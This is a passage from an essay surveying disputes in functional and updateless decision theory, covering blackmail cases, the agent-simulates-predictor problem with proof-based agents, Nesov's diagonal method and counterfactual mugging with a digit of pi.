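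To make the harm of refusing more vivid, the critic replaced the program with a curse that kills both people unless the agent pays $1,000. This changes the case less than it seems to, because the threshold is still 0.1% if the agent values her life at $1,000,000, and falls to 0.01% if she values it at $10,000,000. The critic also conceded that a perfect predictor would never have cursed an FDT agent. Such an agent dies only if the blackmailer makes a very rare mistake, as in MacAskill's bomb case.

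In one reply, a commenter conceded more to the critic than adherents usually do. The commenter thought that UDT might be "doomed" for an analogous reason, because an agent may have to treat some things as in the "logical past", meaning settled before it chooses. But the commenter called blackmail a bad example of this and thought that FDT and UDT both get it right.

The reason given was that an agent who followed the critic's advice could be exploited. Other agents could work out which choice-related facts the agent was willing to update on, and then arrange those facts to suit themselves. If a blackmailer forecasts accurately, either she sends the letter and the agent pays, or she sends nothing and the agent would have refused. She makes money only in the first case. She can bring that case about by writing first if the agent treats a letter as settled once it has come, but otherwise she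 has nothing to gain by writing.

I think this is the best argument for refusing,

 though it shows why an agent should want to be a refuser before any letter comes, and the critic never denied that. What remains in dispute is whether the same reason still applies to someone who already has the letter.

Another defender of refusing tried to avoid that question by arguing that the agent chose earlier, when she put herself into a state of mind in which she would not give in. According to this commenter, the best outcome would be to make an unbreakable commitment, escape nearly all blackmail and then break the commitment if a letter came anyway, but this is impossible because a commitment she would break never protected her. The commenter admitted that this is not the official view. On the commenter's view, the agent can say that refusing is now a bad idea but that she has given up the ability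 to do anything else, whereas an FDT agent would say that she could pay and chooses not to. The critic replied that real people who reason this way feel forced to carry out a commitment that has become bad for them.

A third commenter defended refusal without any unusual theory, arguing that whoever pays once will face more demands. That is good advice about ordinary blackmailers, but it doesn't help here because one can stipulate that the curse works only once.

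### The emperor and the bear

The same discussion produced a harder test. An emperor likes to watch his bear chase captives through a forest. A captive can't outrun the bear, but has a 25% chance of tiring it out by dodging around trees. A poor chase spoils the bear's training, so the emperor would rather free a captive who won't run. The captive therefore shouts that he will stand still and bare his throat. The emperor, who reads faces with 99% accuracy, studies him and replies that the captive won't do this, but would have gone free if the claim had been true. The emperor then opens the cage.

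If the accuracy applies equally to both kinds of captive, the chances of survival are:

- Stand still: 0.99, because the emperor frees all but one in a hundred such captives.
- Run: 0.99 × 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.2575.

FDT therefore recommends standing still, although a captive who does so once the bear is charging will certainly die. The recommendation holds as long as the emperor is right more than about 57% of the time. The sums differ from those in mechanical blackmail, although the case is sometimes treated as the same problem with higher stakes. FDT recommends paying a blackmailer with 99% accuracy, because giving in costs only a thousandth of the threatened damage. For the captive, giving in means a 75% chance of death, so he has reason to stand still even if the emperor is a mediocre judge of faces.

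The critic objected that the captive has to choose after the bear is already loose. A commenter answered that this confuses order in time with order in logic. The emperor opens the cage before the captive acts, but he opens it *because* the captive is going to run. If the captive were going to stand still, the emperor would have foreseen this and kept the cage shut. In FDT's diagram, the open cage therefore depends on the captive's decision, even though the cage opens first.

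That commenter deliberately set aside the emperor's errors, and the answer is less complete once they are included. In one case out of a hundred, the emperor releases the bear on someone who will stand still. For that captive, it is false that the bear is loose because he was going to run. The adherent has to say that he should stand still anyway, for the sake of the 99 others like him who walked free.

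Another commenter asked what the 99% measures. Most captives presumably run, so an emperor could be accurate overall by always predicting that they will, yet be useless at judging a committed follower of FDT. The captive can use the figure only if he believes it holds among people who feel as determined as he does. The commenter found that a strange thing to believe, but held that a captive who does believe it should not run, since running amounts to choosing to have the bear released.

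How the emperor reads faces also matters. In the comments on *On Functional Decision Theory*, a reader signing as D pointed out that FDT's verdict depends on how the prediction is made. If the emperor only detects nervousness, and nervous people tend to run, then his judgement may be related to the captive's choice in the way the lesion is related to smoking. In that case standing still gains the captive nothing, and under FDT he should run.

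### What should a refuser infer from the letter?

Refusers sometimes receive blackmail letters even when the sender has made no mistake. In "XOR blackmail", another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, an agent has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and infallible predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, writes to her if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on getting the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay. Evidential decision theorists pay, because paying would be good news about the house. Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse, because the letter has no effect on the termites. A refuser who gets this letter learns that she has termites.

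A refuser who gets the mechanical blackmail letter learns that something she was told is false. Perhaps the blackmailer is not a perfect predictor or didn't consult the prediction, or perhaps the agent is not a refuser. artifax, commenting on Schwarz's post, drew the last conclusion, arguing that if the blackmailer can't be wrong, anyone who gets the letter can be certain that she will not follow FDT. Some LessWrong commenters went further and said it makes no sense to ask what she *should* do, because she either pays or isn't in this situation.

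Soares discusses problems of this form in *Notes on Can you control the past*, comments he wrote for the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He imagines someone saying, "You may have either a cookie or a bonk on the head", and adding that the listener is going to choose the bonk. If the listener reaches for the cookie, she makes the description false, and she can't know what she will get until somebody explains what happens in that case. In Parfit's hitchhiker, Soares's main example, the answer is that a person who wouldn't pay dies in the desert, and in mechanical blackmail it is that a person who would refuse gets no letter.

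He splits a problem with a fallible predictor into the cases where the prediction is accurate and those where it isn't. He argues that everyone agrees about the inaccurate cases and that all the main theories agree about how to combine the two, so anyone who disagrees with him must disagree about a perfect predictor.

When the method is applied to the letter, a case counts as inaccurate if the blackmailer would write no matter what the agent was going to do. Refusing saves $1,000 in the accurate cases and costs an extra $999,000 in the inaccurate ones, so the two balance when one case in a thousand is inaccurate, the same threshold as before. But the agent gets this result only if she weights the cases as she would have done before the letter came. If she is sure that she would refuse, and she updates on the letter, she gives the accurate cases no weight, because an accurate blackmailer would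 not have written to her. She then concludes that she should pay. The theories may therefore agree about how to average the cases but disagree about whether the letter changes the weights.

One commenter came close to accepting the update. The commenter wrote that an agent should refuse whenever the blackmailer's choice depends on hers, but that if she is committed to refusing and gets a letter anyway, the blackmailer's choice never depended on hers. However, only a refuser can draw this inference. If she pays because of it, she is someone who pays when a letter comes. An accurate blackmailer would have written to her, so the letter is no longer evidence of a mistake.

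She can avoid the circular reasoning if she has evidence that doesn't depend on her own refusal. Suppose she learns that everyone in the city got the same letter. Then the blackmailer clearly didn't consult a prediction about her, so her diagram needs no arrow from her decision to the letter, and FDT tells her to pay. She would have to be confident that a blackmailer who predicts accurately couldn't fake such a mailing.

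### Schwarz's one-dollar demand

Schwarz, who holds none of these theories, objects to refusing. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he describes someone who will be ruined if an indiscretion becomes public, and who can prevent this by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim is certain that nothing similar will happen again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. The victim probably wouldn't be in this position if she were someone who refuses, but he considers this irrelevant because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

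A reader named James replied that FDT recommends paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. If paying $1 would prevent $100,000 of damage, FDT recommends paying as long as the blackmailer writes to more than one in 100,000 refusers. Schwarz agreed but noted that some blackmailers are more reliable than that. If this one wrote to only one refuser in a million, refusing would cost 10 cents on average, so FDT would still recommend that the victim refuse to pay the $1, even though she would then be ruined.

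Adherents also reply that refusers do better overall. As artifax put it, either the predictor is perfect and the bad case can't happen, or it is imperfect and the bad case is rarer than the good ones. Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he would rather test a theory by how well its followers do in a wide range of decision problems, however those arose. By that test the victim should pay, because she already has the letter when the comparison starts. He admits he can't prove that this is the right test.

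Another adherent, dxu, argued that the victim can't be sure she is real, because the story could be describing the hypothetical person whose behaviour the blackmailer is forecasting. On this view, she is almost certainly real if she pays but probably hypothetical if she refuses, in which case her refusal protects the real person from ever getting a letter. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He could see what dxu probably meant, but found no argument that it matters to rational choice. As with the bomb, dxu's argument is stronger if the blackmailer predicts by running a conscious simulation. But in that case a causal decision theorist who cares about the real person may also have a reason to refuse, and a blackmailer could instead predict from body language without simulating anyone.

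Schwarz also finds it odd that FDT recommends refusing because of a situation in which no letter comes and the agent therefore has nothing to refuse. He takes this to show that FDT's recommendation can't be based on what would happen if she performed the act. Adherents can agree, since they evaluate outputs of a function, not physical acts.

To build agents who resist blackmail, Schwarz would give them different desires. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse on purely causal grounds, and blackmailers will learn to avoid her. James objected that this blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and her strategy for reaching them. The proud agent and the FDT agent also behave differently when the blackmailer is less reliable. In mechanical blackmail with 99% accuracy, an FDT agent pays, while one who values her pride at more than $999,000 refuses and loses $10,000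 on average.

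## Agent simulates predictor: when more computing power loses money

In *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem*, a trolley keeps the agent from working out what Omega forecast. In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a case in which the agent can work out the predictor's forecast, and this ability costs it $999,000. Vladimir Slepnev published the case on LessWrong in 2011 as "agent simulates predictor".

The boxes and payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem. The predictor is too weak to simulate the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. That can be enough, just as someone can know that a calculator will show an even number for 7,391,448 × 3,117 without doing the multiplication. The agent runs UDT and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full. Drescher reasoned as follows:

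1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns the forecast.
2. The forecast, whichever it is, now has probability 1. It keeps that probability whether the agent supposes that it will take one box or both.
3. With the forecast held constant, the second box adds $1,000, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can't carry out the agent's simulation, but it can follow steps 1 to 3, because they lead to the same choice whatever the simulation shows. It therefore forecasts two boxes and leaves box B empty.
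5. The agent's simulation correctly shows this forecast. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

The forecast and the simulation are both correct, but a program with a single instruction, to take box B, would get $1,000,000 from the same predictor. Drescher concluded that the agent would do better with a different decision theory if that theory does not recommend taking both boxes here and the predictor can work this out.

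### The Prisoner's Dilemma behind the problem

Drescher credited Wei Dai and others, who had already discussed a similar difficulty in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Wei Dai restates his version in *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA*, a collection of his old mailing-list posts. Two UDT agents play the game once. Agent A must choose within 10^100 steps of computation, while agent B's limit is a number too large to write out in full. B searches for proofs about what will follow if it cooperates or defects. It has time to find a proof that traces A's entire computation and ends with A's choice. A's choice then looks fixed to B, so B defects.

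Wei Dai called this "unintentional simulation". A record of a program's steps is a proof of the program's output, so a long enough search for proofs will include a simulation of A, even though B never decides to run one.

The day after an exchange with Nesov on the same mailing list, Wei Dai described two more variants of Newcomb's problem. In one, Omega runs an exact simulation of the agent for 10^100 steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulated agent chooses one box within that time. The real agent has 10^200 free steps, but if it thinks for 10^101 steps and then takes one box, the box is empty. In the other variant, the agent may choose one of a million boxes, and Omega has put $1 million in every box except the one it expects the agent to choose, so the agent gains by being hard to predict. Wei Dai pointed out that in both cases the predictability of the agent's computation matters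 as much as its final choice. An agent that compares only choices, or only policies, doesn't take this predictability into account.

### Does the forecast depend on the choice?

Drescher devised his case as a problem for UDT, but it is just as hard for FDT. Under Equation 4, the agent should take one box if the diagram has an arrow from the agent's function to the forecast, and both boxes otherwise.

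There is a good case for drawing the arrow, because the predictor derived its forecast from the agent's theory. If that theory had recommended taking one box, a predictor that reasoned correctly would not have forecast two. An FDT agent already lets the forecast vary when she sees that a transparent box is full, so it would be odd to hold the forecast constant when she learns it by calculation.

However, equation 4 puts observations in the name of the node, where they do no harm, but has no similar place for the results of calculations. Those have to go into the agent's probabilities or its diagram, and in either case the agent treats a forecast it has calculated as a settled fact. UDT has the same problem, because it sets aside observations but not mathematical facts, such as the output of the predictor's program.

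In the comments on his 2010 post *Another attempt to explain UDT*, Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, listed the case among the open problems of decision theory. A reader asked whether a UDT agent wouldn't take one box anyway, full or empty, for the same reason it pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. Slepnev answered that the existing versions of UDT would find no proof that taking one box leads to a forecast of one box. To prove this, the agent would have to know that it would use only a small fraction of its computing power in the search, which it cannot know.

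Another commenter later argued, as that reader had suggested, that simulating the predictor is no different from seeing through the boxes. The agent will find one forecast or the other, so it has the same four policies as before. Taking one box in both situations is best, except that a rebel, which does the opposite of the forecast it finds, earns more if the predictor would forecast one-boxing for it with a probability above 1000/1001. Slepnev replied that this type of diagram hides the real difficulty, which is uncertainty about mathematics. The commenter agreed that the diagram gives an uncontroversial answer once it is drawn, but that a theory still has to justify drawing it this way.

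Vladimir Nesov denied that the case counts against UDT. In the 2010 thread he compared the predictor to a rock, because its forecast doesn't depend on the agent's decision. On this view the story assigns the UDT agent an empty box, and taking both boxes is the best anyone could do with an empty box. Slepnev had pointed out that a human could win in this situation. Nesov thought that this compared two different problems, one with a full box and one with an empty box, and that the human's better result doesn't show that the UDT agent chose badly in its own problem.

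Drescher agreed that the forecast doesn't depend on the decision in UDT's sense of "depend". He asked whether that is the right sense for making decisions, and noted that UDT's own answer can't settle this. Thirteen years later, Wei Dai returned to the thread to say that the problem was still open and that the predictor is not a rock. A rock would have left box B empty for any agent, whereas this predictor leaves it empty because of how UDT agents treat mathematical facts. It reasons that a UDT agent will inevitably simulate it, update on the result and then prefer two boxes, whatever the forecast was.

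That reply seems right, but it shows only that the forecast depends on the agent's theory, not that it depends on the choice the agent makes after running the simulation. To show that as well, an adherent needs the missing theory of logical counterfactuals, which would explain what would be different if the agent's function had another output.

### Agents that search for proofs

A proof-based agent replaces the diagram with mathematics. It searches for proofs of the form "if I do this, I get that" and takes the action with the best provable result. Soares and Fallenstein define a version for UDT. The agent receives the source code of its environment, *E*, and of its own algorithm, *A*, together with a list of possible outcomes, best first. For each outcome *o* in turn, it goes through the available policies and checks whether there is a proof of

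$$A() = \pi \;\rightarrow\; E() = o$$

which states that if the algorithm returns policy π, the environment yields outcome *o*. It adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof. If it finds none for any outcome, it adopts the first policy in alphabetical order.

The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since programs and their steps can be coded as numbers, Peano arithmetic can also prove facts about what programs do. Nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are in the environment, because a proof about the environment covers them wherever they occur.

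In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Vladimir Nesov (2012) writes the ordinary Newcomb's problem as a few lines of code that call the agent's function once to fill box B and again to collect the money. From this code the agent can prove that one box yields $1,000,000 and that both boxes yield $1,000. It looks first for a way to get $1,001,000, finds no proof, then looks for a way to get $1,000,000 and takes one box. (This assumes that it doesn't first find one of the misleading proofs to which such agents are prone.)

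For a proof-based agent, the dispute about the arrow therefore becomes the precise question of whether the agent can prove that box B is full if it takes one box.

### LaVictoire's two models

The mathematician Patrick LaVictoire gave two models with opposite answers. Both use a second set of axioms, ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger than Peano arithmetic and proves that Peano arithmetic is *sound*, meaning that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. If Peano arithmetic is consistent (free of contradictions), it can't prove even that ZFC is consistent.

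In each model, one player has stronger axioms but can examine proofs only up to some length *N*, while the other has weaker axioms but can examine every proof.

| Model | Agent | Omega | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC, proofs up to length *N* | Peano arithmetic, all proofs | One box, $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | Peano arithmetic, all proofs | ZFC, proofs up to length *N* | Both boxes, $1,000 |

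Omega looks for a proof that the agent will take one box or a proof that it will take both. Omega fills box B if it finds a proof of one-boxing and leaves the box empty otherwise. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the action in the first proof it finds, or both boxes if it finds none.

LaVictoire starts with a lemma about programs that return 1 or 2. If ZFC has a short proof that such a program stops within *N* steps, then ZFC also has a short proof that the program returns 1 if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it does. If Peano arithmetic proves that the program returns 1, then it does, because Peano arithmetic is sound. Conversely, if the program returns 1, this can be proved in Peano arithmetic with a record of the whole run. The record might be enormous, but ZFC only has to prove that it exists,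 which takes a proof of length roughly log *N*.

In the model where the agent trusts the predictor, the agent can apply the lemma to itself. It proves that it will take one box if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it will, and so if and only if Omega fills box B. Taking one box therefore yields $1,000,000.

Suppose the agent first found a proof that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. It would immediately take both. Omega could prove this by tracing the agent's run and would leave the box empty, so the payoff would be $1,000. But the same run can be traced in ZFC, so ZFC would prove two different payoffs for the same action, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent. The same argument rules out the other misleading proofs that could come first. The agent therefore takes one box. Because its search ends after a finite number of steps, Omega can prove that it takes one box, and fills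 the box.

Now swap the axioms and the search limits. Omega's search is limited, so Peano arithmetic can trace it to the end and prove what Omega forecast. There are two possibilities:

- If Omega forecast one box, the agent can prove that box B is full. It finds a proof that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, which is the first thing that it looks for, and takes both.
- If Omega forecast two boxes, the agent can prove that box B is empty. It finds no proof of $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, then finds one that taking both yields $1,000, and takes both.

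This argument has a short proof in ZFC. Omega therefore proves that the agent will take both boxes, even though it can't follow the agent's search, and leaves box B empty. Slepnev's 2011 model works in much the same way.

The swap changes both the axioms and the amount of search, but stronger axioms would not help the agent. As long as it can trace Omega's search and looks for $1,001,000 first, it will take both boxes if it finds that box B is full. An Omega that proves only true statements can therefore never prove that the agent will take one box. Omega's own axioms affect only *why* the box is empty. With ZFC, Omega can prove that the agent will take both boxes, while with weaker axioms it may find no proof and leave box B empty by default.

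The result doesn't depend on the limit *N* either. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, replaces the limited searches with oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions no program can settle in general. One agent has an oracle for what ZFC can prove. The other has weaker axioms but a more powerful oracle, for what can be proved from Peano arithmetic plus every true statement that some checkable property holds for all numbers. The agent with ZFC again takes one box, while the agent with the more powerful oracle takes both and finds box B empty.

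### Is it right to take both boxes?

LaVictoire's models don't show whether the losing agent has made a mistake. One commenter suggested that the agent may be right to take both boxes, because it can't prove from its own axioms that Omega's are consistent. If Omega's axioms, ZFC, were inconsistent, Omega could prove that any agent does anything, and its forecast would carry no information about this agent. An agent that can't rule this out has some reason to treat the forecast as a fixed part of its environment.

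A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post made a related complaint, that the post's model gives the predictor an unfair advantage. The predictor has an axiom stating that the agent's reasoning is consistent, but the agent has no matching axiom about the predictor. The reader noted that giving the agent one wouldn't fix this, since both systems would then be inconsistent. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* raises a different doubt, that the payoff depends on the complexity of the agent's algorithm as well as on its choice.

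The commenter who offered the first defence still found the agent's reasoning worrying. If the agent were merely unsure about Omega, it should prove nothing about what one-boxing yields, but it proves that taking one box yields $0 and doesn't prove that it yields $1,000,000. The $0 statement is true in formal logic, where any "if" statement with a false first half counts as true, and box B is in fact empty, but the statement is a poor guide to what agents who take one box receive.

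Slepnev treated the loss as a fault in the theory. He observed that it is easy to write a program that wins this one game, but he wanted a general theory that would win it without special instructions. The existing versions of UDT couldn't do this because they had "no concept of 'stop thinking'".

### What if the predictor finds no proof?

Other readers thought the problem as stated had no answer. One objected that it assumes both that the predictor foresees the agent's choice and that the forecast stays the same whatever the agent chooses. Drescher's story uses the first assumption to work out the predictor's action and the second to work out the agent's. The two are compatible if the agent takes both boxes whatever the forecast is, as it does in steps 1 to 5. They conflict only for someone who thinks the second assumption is a mistake, so this objection restates the dispute about the arrow.

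One critic complained more specifically that the problem doesn't say what the predictor does if it finds no proof either way, which the critic thought would happen if the agent simulated it. Slepnev accepted that this was underspecified and guessed that the predictor should then leave box B empty. The problem is also underspecified if the agent is a conformist, which takes one box if it finds a forecast of one and both if it finds a forecast of two. Either forecast would be correct, and which one the predictor makes may depend on the order in which it examines proofs.

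The commenter who had compared the case to transparent boxes proposed a simple fix, in which the predictor searches only for proofs, up to a certain length, that the agent takes one box, and fills box B if and only if it finds one. The commenter compared this predictor to FairBot, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate.

This repair makes the problem complete, but Slepnev thought that a UDT agent would still take both boxes. If the predictor found its proof and filled the box, the agent could work this out and would take $1,001,000, so the predictor would have proved something false. To cooperate as two FairBots do, the agent too would have to restrict the proofs it looks for.

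The repaired predictor works well for an agent that would leave the $1,000 if it found box B full. The commenter sketched an argument from Löb's theorem, which says that if a system proves "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it also proves the statement. Here the statement is "the agent takes one box". If the predictor can prove it, box B will be full, and this agent will take one box. The statement is therefore true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it is provable. If the predictor can search far enough to find the proof, it fills the box, and the agent gets $1,000,000 even though it could have calculated the forecast.

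So the predictor's side of the problem can be repaired, but only an agent that would already turn down the extra $1,000 on learning that the box is full benefits from the repair. Slepnev had suggested restating the case like Drescher's transparent-box problem, with the predictor asking what the agent would do if it found both boxes full. That would also make the question precise, and FDT would then give the same answer as it does when the agent can see the money.

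### Nesov's diagonal method

If the predictor's behaviour isn't the problem, the agent's design has to change. A reader of Slepnev's post asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any very long proof would earn it only $1,000. Slepnev replied that the agent could safely find the long proof and learn the forecast, as long as it ignored both and took one box. But the current theory had no rule for ignoring a proof, and he didn't know how to write a general one.

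Nesov suggested that the agent might decide quickly, using only a small part of its computing power. A predictor can follow a short chain of general reasoning but not a decision that rests on a long simulation. Nesov tried to turn this idea into a method in a 2012 post.

Nesov starts from the classic argument that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, one could write a program that looks up the prediction about itself and does the opposite, making the prediction wrong. Logicians call this a "diagonal" argument. Nesov proposes that an agent can use the same trick on purpose, to make certain facts impossible to prove at an early stage of its reasoning.

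He applies it first to the agent's own decision. An agent that proves too early that it won't take one box can then prove anything about what would follow if it did, so it can no longer compare its options sensibly. To prevent this, the agent follows a rule for the first *M* steps of its search that if it proves it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. If the agent's axioms are sound, it never has to do this, because whatever it proves is true and following the rule would make the proved statement false. The agent therefore finds no such proof during those steps, and its choice stays open until it has compared the payoffs.

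The difficulty is choosing *M*. Suppose the proofs that correctly connect each action to its payoff have length *L* or less. If the agent also found a proof of length *L* or less that taking one box yields nothing, it could combine this with the correct proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000. Both can hold only if the agent doesn't take one box, so it could prove that it doesn't, in a proof only slightly longer than 2*L*. If *M* is large enough to cover proofs of that length, the rule excludes the combined proof, and therefore the misleading one too. A commenter noticed that the number of protected steps is part of the agent's own code, so increasing it could also increase *L*. Nesov agreed that this was possible and said the method needs an upper limit on *L* that allows for it.

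For Drescher's problem, Nesov makes the predictor's decision unprovable too. He assumes that the predictor tries to prove that the agent takes one box and forecasts two boxes if it fails. The agent adopts the rule that if it proves within *M* steps that the predictor forecast one box, it takes both. A sound predictor forecasts one box only if the agent does take one box, so the agent can't find such a proof within those steps. But it may still prove that if it takes one box, the predictor forecast one box, which is enough to compare its options. If it finds this proof early, it takes one box without running the long simulation, and its reasoning may be short enough for the predictor to follow.

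Slepnev asked whether the agent's threat to take both boxes wouldn't make the predictor forecast two boxes. Nesov answered that the threat applies only if the agent proves the forecast unconditionally, which it isn't supposed to do in time. Wei Dai objected that an agent that goes through all proofs up to a certain length will find the one that simulates the predictor, and that the rule can't prevent this except by making the predictor forecast two boxes. Nesov replied that the protected *M* steps are very few compared with what the agent could do, and too few to simulate the predictor, so the agent stops before it reaches that proof.

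This answers Wei Dai's objection only if *M* is large enough for the agent to find the conditional proof but small enough to exclude the simulation, and the predictor has enough computing power to follow the agent up to that point. Nesov did not prove that all three conditions hold. His open problems included proving that the agent takes one box and that the predictor forecasts this. Wei Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world are opponents whose decisions it should keep unprovable. Nesov had no complete answer, but he suggested that the agent might keep as many facts as possible unprovable, so long as it could still prove what they would be *if* it took one action or another. He thought this might be what it means to control a fact.

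### Deciding how long to think

Wei Dai had proposed a different remedy, UDT2, in January 2011. A UDT2 agent compares the programs it could turn itself into, and also how long to think before doing so. In his Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents could turn themselves into a program that simulates the original pair and cooperates only if each of them adopts this same program before a deadline. If B simulates A and learns that A has adopted the program, B can prove that A will defect unless B also adopts it in time, so the simulation now gives B a reason to cooperate.

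Wei Dai believed that UDT2 also solves Drescher's problem and his own two variants, but he left out the details. The proposal relies on a part of the agent that estimates the consequences of mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved, and he did not say how to build that part. When he reposted the idea, he wrote that he was no longer very happy with it.

An agent might also learn from experience when to stop computing. In a later discussion among researchers, one participant described an agent that repeatedly plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a slow predictor. The agent considers the hypothesis that the predictor will cooperate if the agent cooperates and runs no programs that need a lot of computation, which guarantees it the payoff for mutual cooperation. The agent could also learn an exact formula for the predictor's behaviour, but the formula depends on the agent's own internal state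 and doesn't specify what that state will be, so on its own it guarantees only the payoff for mutual defection. The agent therefore comes to act on the first hypothesis and cooperates, even though it knows how to simulate its opponent.

Another participant objected that this agent takes one box only for the sake of later rounds. If it expected no further such problems, it would take both boxes, and even a weak predictor could predict this. The reply was that an agent with far more computing power than the predictor can't count on it to be right in the first round, because the agent could use that power to do the opposite of whatever was forecast. The objector answered that the agent *could* do this but has no motive to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it. When Nesov too returned to Drescher's problem thirteen years later, his preferred version likewise left the agent free to simulate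 the predictor or not, and to ignore the result if it did.

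## Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin

An agent that simulates its predictor would end up richer if it could ignore what it had calculated. In counterfactual mugging, however, an agent that ignores what it knows loses $100, and it would have gained money only if the coin had come out the other way.

### The version with an ordinary coin

In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Omega is honest and predicts perfectly. The agent first hears of the arrangement when Omega tells her that the coin landed tails, and she will never meet Omega again. Should she pay?

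Judged from before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If she had known about the game in time, she could have signed a contract that fined her $1,000 for refusing. Nesov rules this out by having her learn of the game too late. He also stipulates that the coin would land the same way in nearly all parallel worlds, so she can't console herself that a copy of her somewhere is collecting the $10,000. (He was not the first to think of such a case. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar one in 2007, which he credited to Korff.)

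Causal and evidential decision theorists update on tails and refuse to pay. TDT doesn't recommend paying either. As Nesov later explained, it coordinates only the instances of the agent that could still exist given what she has observed, and tails rules out the instance that sees heads. According to an overview on LessWrong, Yudkowsky listed the problem in 2009 among those TDT could not solve. Weeks later, Wei Dai used it as the first example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, because UDT never drops the heads branch and so pays. An agent who follows equation 4 also pays, as long as *P* still gives each side of the coin a probability of one half, because her output on "Omega asks me for $100" determines what Omega predicts on heads.

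In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent who would refuse to pay the driver probably never reaches the city. Here, the coin lands tails whatever the agent would do, so someone can accept every FDT verdict on Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker and still refuse to pay the $100.

Chris Leong pressed this point in a 2019 exchange with Abram Demski. An agent who acts as if she had committed to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem gets a million dollars, but an agent who acts as if she had committed to paying here just loses $100. Demski replied that decision theory is thinking done in advance, while both outcomes of the coin are still possible, and that paying is clearly the better plan at that point. Leong objected that this means averaging over both outcomes, including the one whose relevance is in dispute. Demski thought it equally circular to leave that outcome out, since doing so would seem natural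 only to someone who already updates. I don't think either of them settled the disagreement.

An agent might also pay because she cares about what happens in the other branch, perhaps because she believes that branch exists. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) treats this motive as separate from wanting a consistent plan. An agent who cares only about her own branch would not have this reason to pay.

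Some readers of Nesov's post worried about rival predictors, and one invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise play Omega's game. Paying is then worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so she should be a payer only if *p* is below about one third. Other readers answered that once Omega has appeared, the agent knows it exists, while No-mega is still very unlikely. That answer is odd for a defender of UDT because it relies on updating on Omega's appearance. A better answer is that No-mega is no likelier than a predictor who rewards payers, so the two roughly cancel. Either way, the agent needs probabilities for situations she is not in.

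### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Leong and Slepnev independently proposed a symmetric variant, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 whichever way it lands. Omega then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 |
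| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 |

Suppose an agent sees heads and treats her response to tails as fixed. She concludes that paying would only lose her $100. She would reason the same way on tails, so she refuses either way and gets nothing. An agent who ranks policies pays and ends $9,900 ahead however the coin lands. She doesn't have to care about a branch that never happened, because she receives the money in the branch she is in.

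This counts against the principle that an agent should consider only what is consistent with what she has seen, but it doesn't show that she should pay in the original mugging. One critic pointed out that an agent can pay in this version for purely self-interested reasons, just as two identical players can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. She knows that she reasons the same way on heads and on tails, so if she pays, Omega will have predicted that she would also pay on the other side, and she gets $10,000. Paying in the original mugging brings no such reward. Leong accepted the argument and suggested raising the demand on tails to $200, so that she could no longer assume her two choices would match. That change makes it harder to justify paying without thinking in terms of policies, but the agent who pays still gets the $10,000.

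### Replacing the coin with a digit of pi

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (September 2009) replaces the coin toss with a logical coin, a mathematical fact that the agent doesn't know offhand. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided she would have paid on an even digit. The agent can check the digit. The branch in which she receives $10,000 is logically impossible, whereas with an ordinary coin it was possible but didn't happen.

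Omega's prediction is also harder to define. Nesov considers the 10,001st digit, which is 5, so Omega has to decide whether to hand over the $10,000. Suppose the agent is a program that calculates the digit and pays $100 only if it is odd. If Omega runs this program unchanged, the program finds a 5 and pays. Omega would then reward an agent that could collect on odd digits and refuse to pay on even ones. So Nesov has Omega perform surgery on the program, replacing the step that tests whether the digit is odd with the answer "no". The altered program refuses to pay, and the agent gets nothing.

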